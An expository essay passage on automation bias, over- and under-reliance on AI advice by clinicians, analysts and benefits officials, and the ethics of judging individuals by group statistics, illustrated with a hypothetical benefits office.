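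Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 that it didn't. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five, although students might have checked their instruments more if it had failed that often.

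### How attention moves away from the evidence

Researchers once treated automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The system seems to have its task under control, so people attend to something else.

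For the benefits official, the raw evidence is the payslips and bank statements, and phone calls and the backlog compete with it for attention. The official might not open a payslip, or might open it and not take in the figure. If the system is usually right, skipping either step usually does no harm, so the official has no reason to stop.

Skitka's results fit this account only partly. The joystick task needed constant attention, which is when complacency should appear. But students with the aid followed the target no more accurately than the others, and they found the work just as hard. If they gave the gauges less attention, they gained no measurable benefit elsewhere.

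### Bias or reasonable trust

An official who follows a wrong output is not necessarily biased. The official may have searched less of the file, read it properly but demanded too much evidence before overturning the flag, or had good reason to trust the system and been unlucky. These explanations call for different responses. An office can partly distinguish them by measuring d′ (how well the official tells wrong flags from right ones) and the criterion (how much evidence the official demands before overturning a flag).

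| Official | d′ | Criterion | Wrong flags overturned (of 490) | Right flags overturned (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file and weighs it evenly | 1.5 | 0 | 379 | 41 |
| Reads the file but demands more evidence | 1.5 | 0.75 | 245 | 12 |
| Reads less of the file | 0.75 | 0 | 317 | 64 |

Officials let more wrong flags stand if they demand more evidence before overturning a flag, or if they read less of each file. Demanding more evidence also leads them to overturn fewer correct flags, while reading less leads them to overturn more. An office that counts only the wrong flags its officials missed therefore cannot tell whether they need more time with each file or a lower standard of proof.

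How much an official should trust a system depends on how often it is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion for this system's flags is −0.67, so an official with a criterion of 0.75 defers far too much. If the developer improved the system so that 490 of the 670 flags were right, the best criterion would be +0.67, and the same official would defer by almost the right amount.

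An official can also reasonably leave the 9,330 unflagged claims to the system, even though some errors will get through. At 15 minutes per file, checking those claims would take over 2,300 hours, or about 117 hours for each of the 20 incorrect claims among them. Checking the 670 flags would take about 168 hours, or 20 minutes for each wrong flag that the official could catch.

Reviewers can't reliably tell from introspection which of these explanations applies to them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted this and the agents mostly denied it. Memory is unreliable too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights tended to remember seeing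 expected cues that were not there. An official could likewise sincerely but wrongly remember seeing a payslip.

A written record is more useful. For a few dozen files, the official could note which documents they opened, which fact in them supports the flag, and what they would have decided without the flag. If they opened hardly any documents, they didn't look for enough evidence. If their own view was right but they dropped it because of the flag, they gave the flag too much weight. If neither is true and the system is usually right about similar claims, the official probably had good reason to trust it.

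In the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians became less accurate as the AI got worse. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer had already listened to the recordings, and then abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's, so reduced search can't be the main explanation for that group.

Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that claims assessors who approve outputs fifty times a day are unlikely to do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. Assessors with little time may well do worse. But the AI in the trial failed much more abruptly than most real systems do, and a claims assessor can sometimes phone an employer, whereas the physicians had only the recording and a picture.

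Access to an AI can also change how much people think they need to know before they answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They answered more questions than people without it but were right about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. A benefits official who has too little evidence to decide should ask the claimant for more, the equivalent of saying "I don't know". If an algorithm's flag makes the file feel complete, the official may never ask.

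### Radiologists given wrong ratings

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes in detail the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each one looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

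| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on those cases would not have learned how much they depended on it. Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to rate a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

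The gap between the two columns overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions presumably also raised accuracy. To isolate the harm, we would need to know how the same radiologists did without suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes another experiment that made this comparison and found that wrong AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

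The suggestions in the mammogram study did not come from a real AI, and after the first ten, 30% were wrong. Errors that frequent would give a reviewer more chances to notice them in practice. But reviewers could also come to trust a real system over months before it failed, rather than over ten mammograms.

### Doctors who use language models

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis and an argument for it. Early trials found that access to a model did not guarantee better decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 were not significantly better at diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI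 improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither of the last two trials established that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

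Of the 736 answers, the doctors changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. They switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. The counts imply that the model alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors gained from using it but would have done better by accepting all its answers. Most of the answers they lost this way were correct ones they did not adopt.

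The cited sources strongly affected whether doctors accepted the model's answers. When doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Supportive sources also helped them accept the model's correct answers, with acceptance at 77% when they saw such a source and 34% when they didn't.

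The doctors had good reason to care about the sources. When most raters thought a source supported the model's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. The danger is in the other 7%, where a wrong answer comes with a convincing source. However, the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, and doctors whom the model had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only 48 cases in which the doctor was right and the model was wrong.

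A benefits system that quoted the bank deposit behind each flag would create the same problem for the official using it. The quotation is useful if the official opens the bank statement and checks where the money came from, but harmful if the official accepts the quotation in place of that check. Other kinds of explanation have also had disappointing results. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

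There is some evidence that doctors don't simply adopt whatever a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in ordinary practice. Researchers who read the doctors' notes did little better than chance at telling whether the doctors had had help from the chatbot, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors evidently copied little of the chatbot's assessments into their notes. However, the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot, so we can't tell from the trial how they would have responded to a persuasive mistake.

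### Analysts who took the agent's side

Many reviews involve questions with no single right answer. A benefits official, for example, might have to decide whether regular gifts from a relative count as income under vague rules. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of who settles such questions when an expert works with an AI agent.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Anthropic asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with its agent, Claude Code. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether its advisory programme was worth expanding. The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and another was whether to count each farm equally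 or weight farms by production. For every specialist and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists didn't know about the coin flips.

The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. If they had already taken a side, they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation, to expand the programme or end it, was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

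When the specialists later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have known that the agent influenced them, because people who are asked to justify a choice usually give their reasons rather than their sources. A good argument is also no worse because an agent made it first. The study can't distinguish specialists who were persuaded from those who just went along.

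Neither option was wrong, so the 86% measures deference, not error. The specialists also had reason to defer. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An agent that prevents so many mistakes is worth consulting on matters of judgement too, although its skill at coding is no evidence that it is right about what a cooperative should value.

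The trial was small, and KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Neither point is likely to explain a difference as large as 86% against 50%.

The result matters most when many reviewers use the same system. If ten officials each interpret a vague rule for themselves, some will be strict and others lenient, and the disagreement may lead someone to clarify the rule. If all ten adopt the system's interpretation, the office will see a consensus that is based on only one opinion.

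### Algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Algorithm aversion got its name from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Professionals who reject good advice can do a lot of damage. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they could override, and the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues tested gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

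The same group of professionals can trust wrong outputs and distrust correct ones. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared how much physicians trusted different models' outputs with whether those outputs were correct. For a model that reasoned without using tools, the paper reports an over-reliance rate of 27% and an aversion rate of 53%. Both rates were lower for an agentic model, which looked things up and let the physicians follow what it had done. The study measured which output physicians said they would rely on, which may differ from what they would do with a patient waiting.

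People may also follow advice only when it suits what they already believe, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call selective adherence. Their 2022 paper on public-sector decisions reported three experiments in the Netherlands that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias in that sense. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a minority group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The pattern did not appear among civil servants tested soon after a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc thought the scandal might have made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

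Selective adherence would be hard to spot in an office's figures. Suppose an official believes that seasonal workers often hide earnings, and so confirms most of the flags on their claims and overturns most of the others. The overall override rate might look reasonable, and the official would seem to be exercising independent judgement, while in fact using the system's flags to justify acting on a prejudice.

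*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes evidence that doctors similarly often dismiss correct recommendations in favour of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that agree with them. By contrast, many of the specialists who worked with Anthropic's agent gave up a side they had already taken, perhaps because they cared less about it. A choice between two ways to weight farms is easier to give up than a diagnosis or a belief about which claimants are honest.

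### When people defer and when they resist

Several conditions seem to push reviewers towards deference.

- Checking is difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as it becomes harder to confirm an output independently. An official who can open the payslip with one click is more likely to look at it than one who has to request it from another office.
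- The reviewer has other work to do at the same time, as Parasuraman and Manzey found for complacency.
- The reviewer sees the output before forming a view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more in this situation, although the heart-sound trial did not find that answering first helped.
- The system has a record of being right, or its output comes with a source that seems to support it.

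Reviewers are more likely to resist an output when they have seen the system fail or can see a flaw in its reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, physicians rejected the agentic model's reasoning as circular or invented in 50 cases, and they ranked its final output first in only one of them. Distrusting an output because its stated reasoning is poor is often sensible, but the output can still be right. Reviewers are also more likely to resist when the output contradicts an opinion they hold confidently, or when following it would be harder to defend than rejecting it.

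These conditions can change while a system is in use. The official might distrust the benefits system in its first month because it absurdly flagged a colleague's mother, then confirm its flags automatically two years later. An office that measured d′ and the criterion only at launch would prepare for the distrust and miss the later overreliance.

### Whether expertise protects reviewers

Expertise reduces over-reliance in some tasks but seldom eliminates it. Experience reduced over-reliance among radiologists who saw wrong mammogram ratings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often than other clinicians do. A likely reason, described in Columbia DBMI's article, is that a physician can use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while a layperson tends to adopt the explanation as their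 own.

Experts may also work differently. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes how 20 professionals thought aloud while completing the same data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they finished less as a result. An employer who counted completed tasks would have rated them below people whose work was wrong. A benefits office that ranks officials by files closed per day has the same problem.

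The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have dismissed areas they found suspicious because the software had not marked them, which would be an error of omission. Six readers are too few to say how common this is, but skilled reviewers lose more by deferring to a weaker system, because more of their own judgements are right.

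In the Anthropic trial, experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce deference, according to the Chinese report. All 50 participants were specialists, so the trial provides little evidence about how experts and novices differ. Each decision also had two defensible answers, so expertise could not have shown that the agent's option was wrong. The radiologists, by contrast, had a mammogram that contradicted the suggestion. Expertise seems to protect reviewers mainly when the case contains evidence against the output and they know how to read it. Knowing how seasonal contracts work will therefore help a benefits official review a flag about earnings, but probably not apply a vague rule on gifts.

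### Whether warnings help

The EU's AI Act requires providers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias it names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. But the students in Skitka's first experiment missed two in five of the events that their automated aid failed to announce, even though they knew it was imperfect. They even underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can therefore show automation bias without believing that the machine is infallible. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

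Skitka tested warnings in a second experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions against their instruments, and others that they had to. A third group was taught about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to prevent them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce. Neither the training, nor the prompt, nor a second person significantly reduced this number.

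The prompt did not help with omissions, presumably because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. A "please check" label on flagged claims would do nothing for unflagged ones either. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a colleague who countersigns decisions usually has their own caseload. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of training. With about 32 individuals or pairs in each training group, it could easily have missed a reduction of half an error.

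Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Money had a clearer effect in experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. When participants earned more for right answers and lost something for wrong ones, they followed the AI less, answered more accurately and said "I don't know" more often. They still said it far less often than people who had no AI.

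## When group statistics are applied to one person

An official can give a system's output the right weight and still wrong the person it concerns. Suppose the benefits office replaces its flags with perfectly calibrated scores, so that 90 of every 100 claims scored 90% are incorrect. If the office stops payment on all 100, ten people lose money they were entitled to, even though nobody has miscalculated.

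### Two kinds of generalisation

Those ten people suffered injustice by generalisation, which is the wrong done to an untypical person when someone applies to them a rule that is true of most of their group. The similar name makes it easy to confuse with generalisation error, a system's expected error on new cases. The office could halve its generalisation error and wrong fewer people, but each person it still wronged would have the same complaint.

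Calibration doesn't protect them either. A system that scored all 10,000 claims at 2% would be perfectly calibrated, since 200 of them are incorrect, but it would be useless. A calibrated score matches the share of claims in a group that are incorrect, even if those claims have little in common.

The flags in the invented office raise a simpler problem, because only 27% of them are right. If the office stopped every flagged payment, it would be applying a rule that is wrong about most of the people it affects. HMRC did this when it suspended Child Benefit because of travel records that were wrong about most of the families. Those families could reply that the rule was inaccurate. It is harder for the ten people with scores of 90% to object, because the office can truthfully tell them that its rule is usually right.

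### The pilot's age limit

Statistical discrimination means using one characteristic to judge whether a person has another, because the two are correlated in a group. Orwat (2024) gives the example of flying ability in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*. Checking whether a pilot can still fly safely requires an elaborate examination, while the pilot's age is printed on the licence. An authority that bars everyone above a fixed age avoids the examinations and accepts that it will ground some pilots who would have passed.

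People can apply group statistics to one person without being prejudiced. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, points out that someone who has been attacked by dogs several times will naturally expect it to happen again, and that employers who don't care about gender as such may still use it if it helps to predict performance. Some people with the predictive characteristic will always lack the quality it is supposed to indicate.

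The German constitutional lawyer Gabriele Britz analysed the injustice of judging individuals by group statistics in 2008, and *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms* (Orwat, 2020) applied her analysis to algorithms. This injustice by generalisation occurs, for example, when an age rule shuts "atypical" people out of work they could still do, such as a pilot just over the limit who has excellent eyesight and a healthy heart. Britz also describes a loss of self-presentation. People normally have some influence over how others see them, but the pilot has none over a judgment based on date of birth.

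According to Britz, such a rule can be justified, but only if it has a legitimate purpose and is suitable, necessary and proportionate. Orwat adds that the justification depends on how accurate the rule is, whether anyone understands the causal link behind it, whether it uses data about a group or about the person's own behaviour, and how much harm a mistake would do.

The age limit does fairly well on these tests. A pilot's sudden collapse could kill hundreds of people, and ageing causes illness. Whether the limit is necessary depends on how well a medical examination can identify the pilots at risk. The limit is hard to defend if examinations can do this reliably, but if pilots who look healthy collapse without warning, and older ones do so more often, the authority may have nothing better than age to go on.

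The benefits office has no such excuse, because its officials can look at the payslips. At 15 minutes per file, checking the 100 claims scored 90% would take 25 hours, or two and a half hours for each of the ten people it would spare. That seems worth the time if they otherwise couldn't pay their rent. Pilots also know the age limit years in advance and can campaign against it. Orwat contrasts such published criteria with the categories that machine learning produces, which the people affected usually can't understand or challenge.

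According to Orwat, a risk score usually extrapolates from ratings that some people gave to others. The score therefore does not necessarily predict what the claimant will do or has done. If the office's training data records which payments past officials stopped, a calibrated score of 90% means that officials stopped payment on 90% of similar claims, rightly or wrongly.

### One person in many groups

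How often "people like this" make incorrect claims depends on which people count as similar. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Suppose the system flags a claim from a fruit picker whose bank statement contains an unexplained deposit of £1,900. The official has figures for four groups the picker belongs to.

| Group | Flagged claims | Incorrect claims | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
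| Everyone with a flag | 670 | 180 | 27% |
| Seasonal workers | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| People with an unexplained deposit | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| Seasonal workers with an unexplained deposit | 4 | 1 | 25% |

All four percentages are correct, but they can't all be the chance that the fruit picker's claim is incorrect. A common rule is to use the narrowest group with reliable figures. That doesn't help the official choose between the groups with rates of 15% and 52%, because neither contains the other. Only four claims belong to both groups, too few to rule out a true rate as low as 1% or as high as 81%. If the official keeps adding facts about the fruit picker, the group will soon contain only her, and there will be no statistics for it.

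Using a model doesn't remove the problem, because its developer chooses the groups by choosing which facts to record. Two developers could build calibrated systems that give the same person different scores, such as 15% and 52%.

Hinsch describes a job applicant who is a woman and also belongs to groups defined by age, education, biography and professional record. If women leave demanding careers early for family reasons more often than men do, her gender will count against her, even if she has never thought of leaving. An employer who considers all the other facts about her will judge her less crudely, but her gender will still be a disadvantage. Hinsch concludes that the problem is less the reasoning with probabilities than the information they are based on.

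More information can make the choice of group matter less. Suppose the fruit picker produces a letter from an insurer saying that the £1,900 was compensation for a stolen van, and that such a letter is 50 times as likely when a claim is correct as when it is incorrect. The chance that her claim is incorrect then falls from 52% to about 2%, or from 15% to less than 1%, so the official doesn't have to decide which group was the right one to start from.

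### Whether all judgement generalises

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer would say that the official who accepts the insurer's letter is generalising too. His 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* argues that decisions based on sound generalisations are often at least as accurate as individual assessments, as well as cheaper and more uniform. People who assess each case separately must choose which factors to include and how to weigh them, and their choices can be idiosyncratic. *Generalizing Disability*, a review of the book, notes that this acceptance of classification is far from current attitudes.

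Schauer is right that no reviewer can avoid generalising. The official trusts the letter because insurers' letters are usually genuine. A doctor clears a pilot after a heart examination because other people with similar results rarely collapsed. The studies that followed Meehl's work and compared statistical rules with experts also support Schauer's claim about accuracy, as do the bail judges' results. But it doesn't follow that all generalisations are equally good grounds for a decision about one person.

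Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), uses an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith to explain one difference between inferring something from statistics and observing it directly. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue now. A friend walking past believes it is blue because she sees it. If the screen had been red, the friend would have noticed and the owner would not.

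A flag based on the fruit picker's job is like the owner's belief, because it would be the same whether or not she had reported her earnings honestly. The insurer's letter is more like the friend's belief, because she probably wouldn't have the letter if the £1,900 had been wages. The official can ask whether each piece of evidence would have looked different if the claim had been incorrect.

Huq thinks this difference matters less than it appears. Governments require seat belts and vaccinations on the basis of population figures, and he sees no obvious reason why they shouldn't use such figures for other predictions, such as those about bail. Evidence that depends on what a person did matters more when the state assigns responsibility for a past act, because punishing people who merely fit a profile gives nobody a reason to behave well. But he argues that deterrence is the state's interest,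 so a person can't base a right on it. Governments also use machine learning mostly to make predictions.

The benefits flag is an exception because it concerns whether a claim already made is incorrect. Claimants also have an interest in how the office decides, which Huq overlooks. A seasonal worker can protect her payments by reporting every shift accurately if the office decides by what she reported, but not if it decides by profile.

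### The right to be treated as an individual

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen questions whether statistical discrimination violates a right to be treated as an individual. In his view, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical" (quoted in Huq). An official who ignored the base rate would be at fault, as would one who ignored the insurer's letter.

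This explains what went wrong for the ten people with scores of 90%. The office was entitled to use statistics about them, but it didn't read their payslips, which it already had and could have read in 15 minutes. Awkwardly, the account also seems to imply that an office would treat claimants more as individuals if it bought their phone-location records, because it would then have more relevant information. Orwat sees a dilemma here, because collecting more data to respect people's individuality can violate their right to control information about themselves. He suggests giving the people concerned control over such data, and involving human decision-makers who can gather further facts and weigh them in context.

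Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, agrees that we can generalise about people and still respect them as individuals, but he holds that this respect requires recognising their autonomy. Orwat summarises the two conditions Eidelson set out in 2015. Decision-makers must give appropriate weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how a person has used their autonomy to shape their life. When they judge the person's choices, they must also not disparage the person's capacity to choose for themselves.

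Suppose the fruit picker's score is higher because she failed to report a job three years ago, but she has reported every job within a week since then. Under Eidelson's conditions, the official has to give weight to that later record and mustn't treat her as bound to fail to report again. The phrase "reasonably available" needs a strict reading, or an office could meet the first condition by never asking claimants anything.

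Eidelson's account fits the fruit picker's reporting record better than it fits the insurer's letter. The letter is about a stolen van and is unrelated to how she has lived, but ignoring it would be just as unfair. It would also be unfair to ignore the pilot's healthy heart, even though it may be mostly luck. Eidelson identifies a form of disrespect, but people can also suffer injustice by generalisation when the overlooked facts have nothing to do with their choices.

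Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, doubts that any version of the idea in her title can explain in general why stereotyping is wrong. In one example, a lost five-year-old in a grocery store asks a stranger in an official-looking uniform for help. The child sees the stranger only as a type of person, yet does nothing wrong. In a historical example, staff at a Philadelphia lunch counter in 1965 refused to serve anyone who looked gay or transgender because the management wanted to keep out troublemakers. Protesters wanted the restaurant to judge customers by their behaviour. Beeghly argues that this complaint would stand even if the stereotype had been accurate.

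She thinks that Lippert-Rasmussen's and Eidelson's accounts avoid condemning the child but still fail as theories of wrongful stereotyping, and that the complaint about not being treated as an individual should have a more limited role. That limited role is enough for the benefits office case, because we can see without a complete theory of stereotyping that it is unfair to stop a person's income without reading a letter that would have cleared her.

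### Discretion and consistency

One response is to make the model detailed enough to distinguish the fruit picker from people who hide their wages. Adding facts makes the groups smaller, but the output still depends on which group a person falls into, as the computer scientist Reuben Binns explains in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). Some developers aim for "individual fairness", which means that similar people get similar outputs. But somebody has to choose which facts make two people similar, and then everyone with the same recorded facts gets the same output.

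Binns contrasts judging a person by group statistics with individual justice, which requires assessing people on their own qualities and circumstances. A human reviewer may be able to provide individual justice by examining facts the algorithm doesn't use and considering mitigating circumstances. For example, an official can understand an insurer's letter about a stolen van even though the algorithm's developer probably didn't include a field for stolen vans.

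One objection is that officials are inconsistent. Two of the officials described earlier are equally good at telling wrong flags from right ones, yet the first overturns 77% of the wrong flags and the second only 50%. A claimant with a correct claim that was flagged would therefore have a much better chance with the first official. To a claimant who gets the stricter official, this is as arbitrary as being judged by a group statistic.

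But treating two people differently isn't always inconsistent. Binns gives the example of two students with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language. A college could reasonably regard that student as better qualified. Similarly, the official is consistent in clearing the fruit picker, provided they would clear any other claimant with equally good evidence. Clearing her because she was polite on the phone would be inconsistent.

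Defenders of uniform rules also tend to overlook that these rules fail the same people every time. Hinsch stresses that being rejected without good reason by nearly all employers is very different from being rejected that way by a few. If every employer buys the same screening system, an applicant it misjudges may be turned away everywhere. Individual recruiters make many mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one.

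### A better machine instead of a human

Huq thinks the law should consider a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a right to a human one. He uses "well-calibrated" to mean that the system doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's common standards of performance, not in the statistical sense. In his view, people are often no more accurate or neutral than machines, and an organisation can audit a machine regularly instead of waiting for individuals to object. He also suggests that benefit claimants, who often face stigma, might find a machine less humiliating to deal with.

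This right would help many people, because an improved system makes fewer mistakes across all the cases it handles. It wouldn't help the ten people in the benefits example, because the system that scored them had nothing wrong with it. It also wouldn't be enough for Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story Huq retells. She was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Better software might have prevented the error, but once it had happened, she needed someone to examine her case.

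A right to a human decision would not have helped her either if the employee had just confirmed the result. The reviewer has to be willing and able to find errors in the system's output or relevant facts it didn't have. So a benefits office has good reason to provide both a well-tested system and a reviewer who can investigate. Huq himself excludes some decisions from automation, including those with an ethical component and those for which there isn't enough data. Applying benefit rules often involves ethical judgment, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

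### What the reviewer has to do

To recognise an untypical case, an official needs to know why a characteristic predicts an outcome. Unexplained deposits predict incorrect claims because many of them are undeclared wages, but an insurance payout isn't wages. In the Child Benefit case, a claimant had booked a flight but didn't leave the country because the holiday was cancelled. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, a fact about the person matters only if it bears on the prediction, so the official also has to know which facts the system used. An official who sees only a score can't tell whether the payout explains it.

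Next, the official has to obtain facts that the model lacks, which usually means contacting an employer, an insurer or a landlord. The request should be narrow, because a letter about one deposit settles the question with less intrusion than six months of bank statements. If the decision depends on the future, such as whether a borrower will lose their job in two years, even a careful reviewer has to rely on group rates and the applicant's own record. The reviewer can still consider how much harm a mistake would do, and perhaps offer a smaller loan instead of refusing.

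Often only the claimant knows which facts to look for, so the official has to hear from her before the payment stops. She can answer a specific question, such as "Where did the £1,900 on 4 March come from?", but she can't respond meaningfully to a notice that the system has identified a risk. Orwat cites the German legal scholars Mario Martini and David Nink, who argue that an automated decision treats people as objects when it has adverse consequences for them and they have no proper way to defend themselves. In their view, an algorithm's analysis of personal data doesn't in itself do this.

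The official then has to judge whether what she says matters. The insurer's letter does, because it makes it less likely that her claim is incorrect. If she had reported some earnings late because she was in hospital, the claim would still be incorrect, but the official might have grounds not to penalise her. An official who confuses evidence that a claim is correct with a reason for leniency may record an incorrect claim as correct out of sympathy, and the office will then have false data about how well its system works.

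Finally, the official should give a reason that would hold for similar cases, such as "an insurer confirmed that the deposit was compensation". A colleague could apply that reason to the next claimant, including one the official dislikes. The official should also give this kind of reason when a new fact counts against the claimant. If the written reasons show that insurance payouts cause 30 false alarms a year, the developer can exclude those payouts, and people compensated for a stolen van will no longer have to explain the deposit.

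## Whether human review prevents discrimination

An official who reads the insurer's letter can correct the flag on the fruit picker's claim. But if the system flags foreign fruit pickers more readily than British ones, the official won't learn that from the fruit picker's file. Organisations often rely on human review to stop such discrimination, in which people fare worse because of a characteristic such as nationality, sex or ethnicity. For that to work, the reviewer must be able to see the discrimination in a single case and decide differently because of it.

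### What one file can reveal

An official can see some discrimination in a single file. If the reasons listed beside a flag include "not a British citizen", the official knows that the system counted nationality against the claimant. The official may also see that the system misspelled a foreign name, failed to find the person's tax record and treated the earnings as missing.

Other reasons for a flag are ambiguous. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the postcode as an example of a proxy, a seemingly neutral fact that correlates with something like nationality or ethnicity. An official who sees that a flag depends partly on a postcode can't tell whether people there make more incorrect claims or whether the postcode mainly identifies immigrants.

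Unequal refusal rates never show up in one file, because one person doesn't have a rate. Suppose an office refuses 20% of flagged claims from British citizens and 30% of those from foreign nationals. An official who refuses a foreign national's claim can't know whether the office would have refused the same claim from a British citizen. The number of cases needed in each group to tell two rates apart is roughly:

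n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 20% and 30%, n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 cases per group.

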